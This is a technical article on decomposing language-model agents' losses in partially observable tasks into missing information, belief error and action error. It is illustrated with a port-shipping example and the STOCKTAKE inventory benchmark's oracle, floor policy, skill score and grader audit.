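AIM-Bench also has a one-period task with a different kind of optimum, although Deb and Krishnan's comparison of benchmarks lists only its hindsight optimum. A shop orders stock for one day and discards whatever it does not sell. If it buys units at $3 and sells them at $12, each missed sale loses $9 of profit and each leftover unit loses $3. The best order is the quantity with a 9/(9 + 3) = 75% chance of covering demand. Calculating it requires the distribution of demand but not the actual demand, so it is a fair reference for an agent that knows the distribution. Such an agent has nothing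 to infer, so a wrong order is an action error. GPT-4o's orders stayed at or close to average demand rather than moving to the optimum.

### When a fair oracle can be computed

When the agent has to infer hidden events, a fair oracle has to calculate a posterior from the agent's observations and then choose a good action based on that posterior. Like grading against the posterior, this requires the probabilities that generate the hidden events and the observations, which usually only a simulator's designer has.

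The hidden possibilities must also be few enough to enumerate, or divide into parts that the oracle can track separately. STOCKTAKE has six hidden factors, such as the port, the freight market and demand, each with three to five possible conditions, which makes 3,840 combinations. The chance that a condition will end also depends on how long it has lasted, and allowing eight possible durations for each factor would raise the total to about a billion. But if the factors are independent, the oracle can keep a separate set of probabilities for each, which requires only 192 numbers in this example.

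This shortcut is exact only if the evidence separates too. Suppose the only sign of trouble is a late shipment, which either a blocked port or a failing supplier could cause. Even if the two problems arise independently, they become dependent once the shipment is known to be late, because learning that the port is clear makes a supplier failure more likely. Two separate filters would miss this dependence. Deb and Krishnan avoid the problem by giving each factor its own signal, such as berth waits for the port and a scorecard for the supplier.

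They also prevent the agent's actions from affecting the hidden factors. A Bayesian calculation can handle actions that change the world, as it does for the robot that moves along a row of squares, but such actions make costs hard to compare. If a large order could push a supplier into bankruptcy, an agent and an oracle that ordered different amounts would soon face different suppliers and see different evidence. Their final costs would then reflect different events as well as different decisions. In STOCKTAKE, the simulator fixes all the hidden events before the episode begins, so both policies face the same ones.

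These conditions make the belief exact, but the choice of action is still approximate. Although the factors in STOCKTAKE are independent, their costs interact, because a blocked port does more damage when demand is high. The oracle therefore has to plan for all six factors together, which Deb and Krishnan approximate with simulated futures.

### Approximations and what they cost in certainty

When there are too many possibilities to track exactly, a particle filter can approximate the posterior. It keeps many guesses, called particles, about the hidden state. After each action, it moves every particle according to the model, gives more weight to those that fit the new observation, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. If the port is blocked in 600 of 1,000 particles, the estimated probability that it is blocked is 0.6.

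The estimate is noisy. With 100 independent particles and a true probability of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.05, and reducing it to 0.005 takes 10,000 particles. Rare events are a bigger problem. If a canal has a 0.5% chance of being closed, there is a 61% chance that it is open in all 100 particles. A reference built on those particles would assign the closure zero probability, and an agent that sensibly insured against it would seem to be wasting money.

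Planning adds further errors. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, study an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, tracks the hidden state with particles and plans by simulation. They prove an upper bound on its total loss relative to the optimal policy, with separate terms for errors from the learned model, the particle filter, the simulations and a planning shortcut. The shortcut assumes that the hidden state becomes visible after a set number of steps. If that number is zero, the planner gives no value to an inspection whose only benefit is information. Looking further ahead reduces this bias but makes the simulations noisier, so for a fixed number of simulations the bound first falls and then rises.

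The guarantee holds only under strict assumptions about the environment, and Tan and Xu did not develop it for grading language models. But the same kinds of error affect any approximate reference. An evaluator can estimate the random error by running the reference several times, but this does not reveal the bias, because every run shares it. An agent that falls slightly short of such a reference may therefore have made no mistake.

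For scheduling and routing tasks, optimization software can often find the best plan and prove it optimal. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 planning tasks in which a human or simulated operator holds facts missing from the records, such as that a driver must be back by 10:00. Each plan is scored against a privileged reference, the best plan under the true facts. The loss is 0 for an optimal plan and 1 for one that cannot be carried out.

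The same agents then receive all the missing facts at the start. This makes the comparison with the reference fair without changing the reference, because both now have the same information. The best model's loss on its first plan was 0.03 with the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. It could therefore plan well, and most of its loss came from failing to obtain the right facts. A benchmark could use the same method to remove the part of a privileged oracle's lead that comes from extra information, although giving agents those facts would also remove the need to infer anything from noisy evidence.

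Tang and colleagues also calculate how much each fact matters. In one task, a factory plans a blend of sweets using an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged. An agent that knows the other facts loses nothing by not asking about this one, because no plan could avoid the $450 drop.

In Tang and colleagues' hardest tasks, the software sometimes cannot prove that it has found the best plan, so they report a range for the importance of a fact instead of a single number. A plan's loss may also have to be reported as a range. If the best plan found so far costs 105, and the software has proved that no plan can cost less than 100, an agent's plan costing 110 is between 4.8% and 10% worse than the optimum. Unlike the error of a particle filter, this range is certain to contain the true value.

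### Reading errors from actions alone

Other researchers classify errors without an oracle or a stated belief. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for vending businesses, cites earlier work that measures progress or traces gains and losses to particular actions. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides lost reward into losses from poor exploration and losses from poor use of what the agent has found.

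*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents moving around a grid. The agent learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first, so an agent can find a task, leave to meet its requirements and have to return later. The tasks have meaningless names such as "D7UX", so the agent cannot guess their order from general knowledge.

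At each step, the metric determines which cells are worth heading for:

| Situation | Worthwhile destinations | How the metric counts an error |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready to complete | Unvisited cells | Exploration |
| The final task is ready | The final task's cell | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain | Those tasks' cells | Exploitation |
| Other tasks are ready and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

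A move counts as an error if it neither enters a worthwhile cell nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule alone would miss an agent pacing a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends, because every step brings it closer to one end. The metric therefore also includes a "stale score", which measures repeated movement since the agent last made progress. The score rises when the agent closes a loop, uses the same connection between two cells more than twice, or visits the same cell more than twice. Where several destinations are possible, any move that raises the score is an error. For example, if an agent steps north, returns, steps south and returns, the last move is an error because it puts the agent in its starting cell for the third time.

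Across the 13 models Park and colleagues tested, exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success rates, while exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. The first relationship is strong partly because an agent that never finds the necessary cells cannot finish the task. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every episode, but in the second half Gemini explored more, while Claude tended to go straight to a known goal.

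The metric is deliberately lenient and aims to flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would include, so an agent can take a poor route without making an error. The error rates also depend on the agent's path, because its moves determine how often it faces each situation. Park and colleagues advise against using the rates alone to rank models.

The metric also doesn't show why an agent walked back into an explored dead end. The agent may have forgotten it had been there, which is a mistake about the state of the map, or it may have remembered and still chosen a useless move. Both produce the same path and count as the same exploration error. Asking the agent to list the unvisited cells before each move would help distinguish the two cases.

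One of their experiments suggests that poor tracking was often responsible. A program added a summary to each prompt, listing visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and tasks ready to complete, all derived from observations the agent had already received. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053, and its exploitation error fell from 0.160 to 0.044. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved in the same way, from 51.9% to 88.9% success. But the summary also picked out the useful destinations, which could improve the agent's choices even if it had already tracked the map accurately.

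## Splitting a loss into missing information, belief error and action error

Comparing an agent with one reference policy gives one distance, and that distance usually mixes several causes. An evaluator who runs three reference policies on the same decision can separate them. One is the clairvoyant, a privileged oracle that sees the current hidden state. The others are the fair oracle and the belief-conditioned reference. If each name stands for that policy's expected cost, then

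agent − clairvoyant = (fair oracle − clairvoyant) + (belief-conditioned reference − fair oracle) + (agent − belief-conditioned reference).

This is true whatever the numbers are, because the two middle policies each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The equation is useful because neighbouring policies differ in only one respect:

- Missing information is the fair oracle's cost minus the clairvoyant's. Both choose perfectly, but only the clairvoyant sees the hidden state.
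- Belief error is the belief-conditioned reference's cost minus the fair oracle's. Both choose the best action for a belief, but the reference uses the agent's stated belief and the fair oracle uses the posterior.
- Action error is the agent's cost minus the belief-conditioned reference's. Both start from the stated belief, but the agent may not choose the best action for it.

### The port example in costs

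Return to the port after one report of a long berth wait, when the posterior probability of a blockage is 0.6. The importer needs one shipment. Sea freight costs 10, but if the port is blocked the goods arrive late and the importer loses another 40 in sales, so a sea order costs 10 or 50. Air freight costs 30 and always arrives on time. The agent states a probability of 0.3 and then orders the goods both ways. It pays 40 for freight and loses no sales, because the air shipment arrives on time. (Assume that the spare goods cost nothing to keep.)

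| Policy | Order | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | Air if blocked, sea if clear | 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 |
| Fair oracle | Air, because sea would cost 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 | 30 |
| Belief-conditioned reference | Sea, because at 0.3 it seems to cost 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 | 34 |
| Agent | Both | 40 |

The agent's cost is 18 above the clairvoyant's. Of this, 8 comes from missing information, 4 from belief error and 6 from action error. An evaluator with only the privileged oracle could measure the full 18, and one with only the fair oracle could measure the 10 that was avoidable.

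For the belief-conditioned reference, the evaluator uses the agent's probability of 0.3 to choose the order and the posterior of 0.6 to calculate that order's expected cost. If the evaluator used 0.3 for both, the sea order would appear to cost 22, less than the fair oracle's 30, and the agent's incorrect belief would seem to have reduced the expected cost.

The equation also holds for the actual costs in a single episode, but the terms are then much harder to interpret:

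| Term | Port blocked (probability 0.6) | Port clear (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Belief error | 20 | −20 | 4 |
| Action error | −10 | 30 | 6 |

When the port happens to be clear, the mistaken belief appears to save 20, because it leads the reference to order by sea, which turns out to be cheap. An evaluator therefore has to average the costs using the posterior, or run enough episodes for the effects of luck to even out.

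### Errors that cancel and errors that cost nothing

Missing information and belief error can't be negative when averaged this way. The clairvoyant picks the cheapest order in each state, and the fair oracle picks the order that is cheapest on average, so no policy with the same information can beat either one. Action error can be positive or negative.

Suppose the agent states 0.3 but sends the goods by air. Its expected cost is 30, the same as the fair oracle's. Its belief error is 4, because the best order for a belief of 0.3 is by sea, which has an expected cost of 34. Its action error is therefore minus 4. A comparison with the fair oracle shows no fault, although the agent misjudged the port and then did not follow its own judgement. Deb and Krishnan attribute shortfall against their fair oracle to acting on beliefs rather than forming them, but in this arithmetic the shortfall is the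 sum of belief error and action error. It is 0 here and was 10 when the agent ordered both ways, although the belief error was 4 in both cases.

A negative action error may mean that the agent has a cautious habit that happens to protect it, or that its report was poor and its order reflected a better estimate. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) reanalyses an experiment in which people showed something like the second pattern. Participants looked at charts, reported a probability and decided whether to hire a new player. Their reported probabilities scored well below what the information in those reports could have earned, but their hiring decisions were nearly optimal for the information they had taken from the charts. Judging participants by their reports alone would have greatly understated how well they understood the charts.

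A belief can also be wrong without adding to the loss. If the probability of a blockage is p, the sea order has an expected cost of 10 + 40p, which is less than the 30 for air only if p is below 0.5. Agents that state 0.55 and 0.95 should both use air, so both have a belief error of zero, even though 0.95 is far from the posterior. A stated probability of 0.45 is much closer to the posterior than 0.95 is, but it has a belief error of 4 because it makes sea look cheaper than air.

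*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives a general account of this. Any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule for beliefs by playing the best action for the reported belief and scoring that action. Belief error is a report's expected penalty under that rule. Because the rule is proper but not strictly proper, an honest report of the posterior never has a worse expected score than another report, but often ties with it. For a choice between two actions, all reports on the same side of a threshold get the same score.

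Belief error therefore depends on the prices in the task as well as on the belief. If air freight cost 46 instead of 30, the threshold would move from 0.5 to 0.9. Stating 0.95 would then lead to an air order at 46 when the sea order was expected to cost 34, a belief error of 12, while stating 0.55 would still give a belief error of zero. A benchmark should report the accuracy of stated beliefs as well as belief error, because belief error alone can miss an inaccuracy that would be expensive in a slightly different task.

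Some theoretical results also add up separate errors but do not attribute losses in this way. Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, studies agents that choose among a very large number of tools and finds that an imperfect summary of the history increases the loss by at most an amount proportional to the summary's error. This upper bound holds even when an agent's two errors cancel, so it can't show how much either contributed to a particular result.

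### Regret under the agent's own belief

A related calculation leaves out the posterior entirely. The regret of an action is the amount by which it costs more than the best action for the actual state. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, average the regret over the states using the agent's own estimated belief. Write b(s) for that belief, c(a, s) for the cost of action a in state s, and C(a) = Σₛ b(s) c(a, s) for the expected cost of a under the belief. Let m be the smallest value of C over all actions, and let k = Σₛ b(s) minₓ c(x, s) be the expected cost of choosing the best action x in each state. The expected regret of action a is C(a) − k, and adding and subtracting m gives

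C(a) − k = (C(a) − m) + (m − k).

Okcu and colleagues call C(a) − m the belief-action gap. It is the extra loss the agent should expect, given its own belief, from not choosing the best single action. The other part, m − k, is the expected value of perfect information. It is how much lower the expected loss would be, under the same belief, if the agent could learn the state before choosing instead of taking the best single action.

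For the agent that states 0.3 and orders both ways, C(a) is 40. The best single action is the sea order, so m is 22. With perfect information the agent would expect to pay k = 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. The expected regret of 40 − 16 = 24 splits into a belief-action gap of 40 − 22 = 18 and a value of information of 22 − 16 = 6.

This calculation doesn't use the posterior of 0.6, so it has no term for belief error. Suppose an agent is certain the port is clear and ships by sea. It has no belief-action gap, because sea is the best choice given its belief, and it places no value on information, because it thinks it already knows the answer. Its expected regret is therefore zero. Yet the true expected cost of its order is 34, which is 12 above the clairvoyant's, with 8 due to missing information and 4 to belief error. A low expected regret can come from either good judgement or unjustified certainty.

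If the stated belief equals the posterior, the two calculations agree. Belief error is zero, the value of information equals the missing-information term (30 − 22 = 8), and the belief-action gap equals the action error. Otherwise they can differ a lot, even in sign. For the agent that states 0.3 and sends the goods by air, the belief-action gap is 30 − 22 = 8, while the action error is −4. The gap measures how inconsistent the agent's action was with its stated belief, while the action error measures how much that inconsistency changed the loss. Okcu and colleagues, who apply their split to beliefs decoded from a model's internal activations in a grid world, caution that the split doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure.

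The value of information also determines whether an agent's failure to check is a belief error or an action error. If the importer can learn the port's true condition for a fee of 5, the information is worth 8 at the posterior of 0.6, so the fair oracle pays the fee and its total expected cost falls to 27. An agent that correctly states 0.6 but sends the goods by air without checking pays 30, which is an action error of 3. If the fee is 7, the fair oracle still pays it, for a total expected cost of 29. But for an agent that states 0.3, the information is worth only 6, so given its belief, it is right to ship by sea without checking. The whole loss of 34 − 29 = 5 is then belief error, even though this agent also failed to check.

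### What the calculation requires

These figures depend on the evaluator knowing the agent's objective. With the costs above, ordering both ways is a mistake whatever the agent believes about the port, because it always costs 40 and air alone always costs 30. But an importer who was told never to run out of stock, and knew flights are sometimes cancelled, might sensibly order both ways. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a late delivery, the agent has to guess it, and the evaluator will count an action based on a reasonable guess as an action error.

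Hullman and colleagues argue that a human decision can be called flawed only if the experimenter gave participants enough information for a rational agent to work out the best response, including how responses would be scored. Without this information, participants guess at different goals, and their answers aren't comparable. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants this information in at least one condition.

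The same condition affects the boundary between missing information and belief error. An agent that has only a verbal description of the port's probabilities can reason from it without error and still miss the posterior. If a perfectly rational reader of the description would have arrived at 0.3, the loss of 4 comes from missing information. It would still count as belief error under a fair oracle that has the true probabilities.

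A vague statement of belief makes the split uncertain. If "fairly likely" could mean a probability from 0.4 to 0.7, the belief-conditioned reference might order by sea or by air. The agent that ordered both ways then has either a belief error of 4 and an action error of 6, or a belief error of 0 and an action error of 10. An evaluator can report both possibilities or ask the agent for a number. With several hidden factors, even a separate probability for each may not be enough, because the best order can depend on how likely the port and the supplier are to fail together.

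### Which error comes out first

The division into 4 and 6 also depends on an arbitrary choice. The equation first corrects the agent's choice while keeping its belief, which lowers the cost from 40 to 34, and then corrects the belief, which lowers it to 30. An evaluator could instead correct the belief first. That requires knowing what the agent would have ordered if it had believed 0.6, and the episode doesn't contain that fact:

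| Belief | Agent's own choice | Best choice for the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0.3 | 40 | 34 |
| Posterior, 0.6 | Unknown | 30 |

Perhaps the agent orders both ways only when it is unsure, and would have used air if it had believed the probability was 0.6. Correcting its belief would then save the full 10, leaving no loss due to its choice. Or perhaps it orders both ways whatever it believes, in which case correcting its belief would save nothing and the whole 10 would be due to its choice. The three-term equation gives a belief error of 4 and an action error of 6 in both cases, because the agent's statement and order are the same. Someone deciding what to repair would want to know which case they had.

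The errors interact, so there is no single right order in which to correct them. A common compromise is to average the results from the two orders, which would give a belief error of 7 and an action error of 3 for the agent that hedges when unsure, and 2 and 8 for the one that always orders both ways. But calculating the average still requires the unknown cost.

*Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) makes one such choice of order in an experiment with people. Participants had a limited budget for repeating noisy measurements of private data and then reported forecasts. The study calculates what a rational agent would have earned with each participant's allocation of the budget. The difference between that amount and what the participant earned is the loss from reporting, which includes having the wrong prior, updating badly and misreading the charts. The difference between the rational agent's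 earnings and the best achievable payoff is the loss from allocating the budget badly. Both payoffs in this second comparison assume rational reporting, so the allocation loss is what someone who reports perfectly would lose by allocating badly, and the participants may have lost a different amount.

### Many decisions in a row

In a task that lasts many weeks, an agent's earlier orders affect its situation when it makes later ones. An agent that wrongly expects a blockage in week 3 may order too much, and then be right to order nothing in week 4. A fair oracle that has managed its own stock from the start will place a normal order in week 4, so if the evaluator compares the two orders, the agent's sensible decision will look like another mistake.

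One solution is to have the fair oracle take over from the agent partway through the episode. Let Jₖ be the expected cost when the agent runs the first k of the 26 weeks and the oracle runs the rest. The agent's total shortfall is J₂₆ − J₀, which is the sum of the weekly differences Jₖ − Jₖ₋₁. Each difference is the expected cost added by the agent's decision in week k, made from the position it had actually reached. The evaluator can then divide that week's added cost into belief error and action error by replacing the agent's order with the best order for its stated belief before the oracle takes over.

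This requires a simulator that can restart from any week. It also measures the loss from each mistake as if the oracle would make all later decisions. Surplus stock costs little if the oracle runs it down, but the real agent might keep ordering. The belief-conditioned reference could instead run for the whole episode, but it would then reach states the agent never reached, where the agent's beliefs are unknown. In Deb and Krishnan's simulator, the dashboard readings about the hidden factors are the same for every policy, which removes part of this problem. But stock and orders still carry over from week to week, and an agent that buys a briefing on the canal gets information that other agents lack.

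### Handing the agent a good belief

A swap experiment measures the unknown cost directly. The researcher gives the agent a better belief, lets it choose its own action, and records how much the result improves. In the importer example, the researcher would tell the agent that the probability of a blockage is 0.6 and see what it orders. If the new belief is the exact posterior, any remaining loss relative to the best policy for that posterior is action error.

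Chattopadhayay and Halder ran such an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Opening a door after a single reading has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two readings that agree, the probability of being right is about 0.97 and the expected value is about +6.7, so listening again is better than opening a door after one reading.

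An agent that saw only the latest reading opened a door on the first turn in all 40 episodes and was right in 32. An agent that kept its own belief in free text was also right in 32. When GPT-4o received the exact posterior instead, it listened 1.45 times on average and opened the right door in 38 of 40 episodes. The average discounted return rose from −12.00 to 3.06. In a separate run of 25 episodes with the same settings, however, the agent with the posterior succeeded only 84% of the time.

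After one reading, the posterior contains only that reading and the sensor's reliability, so the number may have corrected the agent's belief or just made its existing doubt harder to ignore. On a larger task, an attack on a computer network with 64 possible hidden states, the exact posterior did not clearly improve the agent's return. The average return was −2.80 with the posterior, −5.40 with only the latest observation and 7.87 with the agent's own free-text belief, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to include conventional planning programs but did not run them, so it is unknown how much action error remained when the agent was given the exact posterior.

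In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a weaker form of the swap on more tasks. Their agents keep the full history but can also query a separate program for where an object is likely to be. The program removes each place the agent has searched and spreads the probability over the rest. Queries don't use up any of the agent's moves. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the household simulation ALFWorld, with a limit of 30 actions, and in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only part of a room, with a limit of 64. They also used a set of simulated science experiments.

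In ALFWorld, a Llama agent did better with access to the belief or with a separate program that warned it about impossible moves, and the two together helped more than either alone. Sonnet already completed most ALFWorld tasks unaided, so belief queries only made it slightly faster. In BabyAI, Sonnet had more room to improve, and belief queries substantially raised both its success and its speed, while the warnings made little difference. This suggests that poor tracking can considerably reduce even a stronger model's performance when the task is hard enough for it.

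Part of the gain may have come from a better record of the past. To test this, Kumar and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen a program that recorded what they had seen but gave no probabilities for unseen objects. This helped in some settings, but the full belief was consistently better. In another test, they changed ALFWorld so that some hiding places were much more likely than others. Adding probabilities to a list of the remaining places left final success about the same, but agents found objects sooner because the probabilities helped them decide where to look first.

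These gains can't all count as belief error, because the program had information the agents lacked. In one ALFWorld task, Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. Without the belief, it searched the fridge, counters, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove until it had used all 30 actions. With the belief, it first received a list of seven possible places, each with a probability of 0.14. The egg was in one of them, the garbage can, and the agent finished in 20 actions. The list came from the game's rules about where eggs can appear, which exclude the cabinets and drawers. Without those rules, an agent could reason perfectly from what it had seen and still search there first. To measure belief error alone, an experiment would have to give both groups the placement rules and only one group the updated probabilities.

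## STOCKTAKE: a benchmark that grades both on the same episodes

STOCKTAKE, which Deb and Krishnan published in July 2026, tests the agent without giving it a better belief. It compares the agent's weekly rationales with the simulator's record of hidden events, and the agent's total cost with the costs of a floor policy and a fair oracle under the same events.

### The importer's task

The agent orders a single product for a European importer that ships it from Asia. It starts with 80 units in stock, and customers want about 20 a week. Its only stated objective is to minimise total cost over 26 weeks, and its instructions list the prices, so the evaluator does not have to guess what the agent was trying to achieve. The instructions also describe how each kind of trouble tends to develop, but give no probabilities or advice on strategy.

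Each week begins with a report on stock, shipments, sales and conditions along the route. The agent can then use several optional tools before it orders anywhere from 0 to 100 units. It chooses whether to ship through the Suez Canal, which takes about three weeks, or around the Cape of Good Hope, which takes about four but avoids delays from canal closures. The agent also picks one of three suppliers. It starts with a contract for the cheapest, whose reliability changes over time, and must sign a new contract to buy from either of the others. It submits the required rationale with every order.

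| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Sea freight | $4 a unit through Suez or $6 around the Cape, adjusted for the supplier and multiplied by the current freight rate |
| Air freight, at most 20 units a week | $15 a unit |
| Missed sale | $20 a unit |
| Stock on the shelf or at sea | $1 a unit each week |
| Goods stuck at a blocked port | $2 a unit each week |
| Defective goods | $15 a unit |
| Briefing on the canal | $30 |
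| Audit of the cheapest supplier | $25 |
| Inspection of an arriving batch | $40 |

The agent can also fix the current freight rate for several weeks, which protects it if rates rise but means it misses any fall.

The main trade-off is between sea freight at $4, air freight at $15 and a missed sale at $20. If a spare unit were worthless, flying one in would make sense only if the chance of it preventing a missed sale exceeded 15/20, or 75%. The real threshold is somewhat lower, because the importer can sell the spare unit later and order one fewer by sea. Extra stock is a cheaper way to prevent missed sales, since holding a spare unit for ten weeks costs $10, half as much as one missed sale. But the agent has to order it early. Even if the agent recognises a two-week canal closure as soon as it begins, a new sea order can't arrive before the closure ends. Air freight arrives the following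 week and bypasses the port.

### Six hidden factors

For each of the six hidden factors, Deb and Krishnan classify the most troublesome conditions as stress.

| Factor | Stress conditions | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Promotion, seasonal rise or lasting decline | Noisy sales figures and a noisier forecast |
| Supplier | Ships nothing, or has failed for good | A punctuality scorecard and the share of recent orders that shipped |
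| Freight | Rates about four times normal | A noisy price index and outlook |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold | Current and expected berth waits |
| Quality | About 6% of goods defective | An inspection result of accept, marginal or reject |
| Canal | Closure | Counts of passing ships and a trade bulletin |

Some of these signs are misleading as well as noisy. The supplier's scorecard is always one level too favourable, so a supplier that has stopped shipping may appear to be only slipping. When ship traffic through the canal collapses, the cause may be a closure or a false alarm, and the figures look identical for the first week. The agent can pay $30 for a briefing that almost always reveals which it is, or wait a week to see whether the traffic returns.

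Stress does not always put the importer at risk of running out of stock. A lasting decline in demand leaves it with too much stock, and a jump in freight rates makes orders more expensive without delaying them.

### The event tape and the fifty seeds

The simulator generates each episode's hidden events from a seed, a number that starts its random generator. The agent's orders cannot change the resulting history, which Deb and Krishnan call a tape.

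They selected fifty seeds and sorted them into three groups by the kind of stress:

- Isolated seeds have separate and mostly short disruptions. On seed 25, the canal closes for weeks 4 and 5, and a customs hold follows in weeks 6 and 7.
- Persistent seeds have disruptions that last for many weeks and overlap. On seed 1, demand rises in week 20 while the port is still congested.
- Compound seeds combine trouble in several factors. On seed 21, the canal closes for the last six weeks, and during that time quality goes out of control and the supplier stops shipping.

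The selection makes the episodes unusually troubled. Of the 1,300 weeks on the fifty tapes, 677 count as stressed.

A fixed tape alone would not give every policy the same evidence. In a shop that records only completed sales, a manager who runs out of stock cannot tell whether two more customers wanted the product or twenty, so the size of an order affects what the manager learns. Bayraktar and Ludkovski (2012), in *Inventory Management with Partially Observed Nonstationary Demand*, analyse this situation for a firm whose demand depends on a hidden state of the economy. They show that the manager can choose the best order using only the current stock and the posterior over the hidden states, but the posterior has to account for demand the firm could not observe.

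STOCKTAKE's oracle likewise works from posteriors and current stock, but its task is simpler because the sales reading is not capped at the stock available. In week 10 of one run on seed 1, the importer had only 27 units to sell, but reported sales were 29. An agent that runs out of stock therefore gets the same information about demand as one that keeps its shelves full.

### The base-stock floor

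The floor policy follows a standard inventory rule called base stock. Each week it orders enough to bring the total of stock on hand and stock on order up to a fixed level,

S = μL + zσ√L.

Weekly demand has a mean μ of 20 units and a standard deviation σ of 4 units. L is 4 weeks, three at sea plus one until the next chance to order. The first term covers average demand over those four weeks, and the second is a safety margin.

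The margin depends on z, which is chosen by the same reasoning as the 75% target in the one-day shop. A missed sale costs 20 and holding a spare unit for a week costs 1, so the target is a 20/21, or about 95%, chance of covering demand. For a normal distribution, that gives z = 1.67, so S = 80 + 1.67 × 4 × 2, or about 93 units.

In practice, the rule mostly reorders what the importer sold the week before. It always ships from the same supplier through Suez, even when there are signs of trouble. It also keeps ordering in weeks 24 to 26, when a sea shipment can no longer arrive before the episode ends. At normal prices and demand, those three orders waste about $270 in freight and holding charges.

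### The oracle

The oracle works from the same weekly report as the agent and makes each decision in four steps.

First, it updates a separate Bayes filter for each factor. Suppose the canal filter gives probability 1 to the canal having been in its "watch" condition last week, which precedes any closure. From there, a closure begins with probability 0.5 and a false alarm with probability 0.2. If the ship counts now collapse, one of the two has happened, so the probability of a closure is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. If the counts stay down the following week, the filter rules out the false alarm.

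Second, the oracle draws about 200 possible futures from its posteriors. Each one specifies how all six factors develop up to the final week. Since the probability that the canal is closed is 0.71, about 142 of these futures start with it closed.

Third, the oracle estimates what each action on a short list would cost in every future. The list covers three order sizes (nothing, four weeks of expected demand or six weeks), both routes and the suppliers under contract. It includes protective measures only when the risk is high enough. For example, it includes fixing the freight rate only if the probability of rising or very high rates exceeds 0.3. Each estimate assumes that all later orders follow the base-stock rule. The oracle uses the same 200 futures for every action, so no action looks better just because it was tested on easier futures.

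Finally, it takes the action with the lowest average cost.

Because the futures are random, the oracle can make different choices when it reruns the same tape. Deb and Krishnan therefore run it 20 times on each seed and use the mean cost, whose standard error is between 0.2% and 1.8%. They describe the result as a fair reference, not an optimum, and an agent can beat it on a particular tape. The filters use the simulator's true probabilities, which the agent does not have.

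### Scoring costs and beliefs

The skill score places the agent's total cost between the two references:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − oracle's cost).

An agent that spends as much as the floor scores 0, and one that spends as much as the oracle scores 1. On seed 1, the floor spent $9,101 and the oracle $6,932. Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, so its score is (9101 − 8539)/(9101 − 6932) = 562/2169 = 0.26.

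Deb and Krishnan interpret this as recovering about a quarter of what seeing the symptoms was worth. But some of the difference between the floor and the oracle has nothing to do with symptoms. An agent that copied the floor but stopped ordering after week 23 would save roughly $270, which is a score of about 0.12 on seed 1.

Dividing by the difference between the references also makes some seeds count more than others. An agent that spends $350 less gains 0.16 on seed 1, but at least 0.5 on the three seeds where the references are less than $700 apart. On another seed, the floor cost less than the oracle's average, so the score is meaningless there. Deb and Krishnan leave that seed out of the averages but include it when counting how often each agent spent less than the floor.

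Two measures compare the rationales with the hidden events. The first is detection lag, the number of weeks from the start of a stress period until a rationale first names the stressed factor as a problem. A stress period is an unbroken run of weeks in which one factor is under stress, and the fifty tapes contain 283. (Deb and Krishnan call these "stress episodes".) If the port becomes congested in week 17 and the agent first reports it in week 18, the lag is one week. A warning before the period starts does not count.

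The average lag covers only the periods the agent detected, so missing a difficult one does not raise the average. The search for a first mention also continues to the end of the run. On seed 25, an agent that missed the customs hold in week 12 but noticed the next one in week 21 would get credit for detecting both, the first with a lag of nine weeks. Such cases must be rare, because the average lags are all under half a week.

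The second measure, the knowing-doing rate, is the share of weeks in which the importer could not meet demand, out of all weeks in which the agent correctly named at least one factor under stress. If the importer missed sales in 30 of 100 such weeks, the rate is 0.30. The factor the agent named need not have caused the missed sales. If the agent correctly reports a jump in freight rates in a week when the importer runs out of stock because of a late shipment, that week still adds to the rate.

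### The grader and its audit

The grader is GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. It labels only the factors that a rationale presents as a current problem, and it has no access to the tape. Its instructions include the rules on benign mentions and precautions, and also require it to count symptoms that the agent reports without comment. For example, "The inspection rejected this batch" counts as naming quality as a problem, even if the agent never writes that quality is poor.

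Deb and Krishnan checked a sample of 30 labels themselves. All 10 labels marking a correct detection were right, as were 9 of the 10 marking a miss, and the tenth was unclear. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 100 weeks with the same instructions as the original grader. The two graders returned exactly the same set of factors in only 43% of weeks. But the metrics use only the factors that were both named and truly under stress, and on those the graders agreed in 89%.

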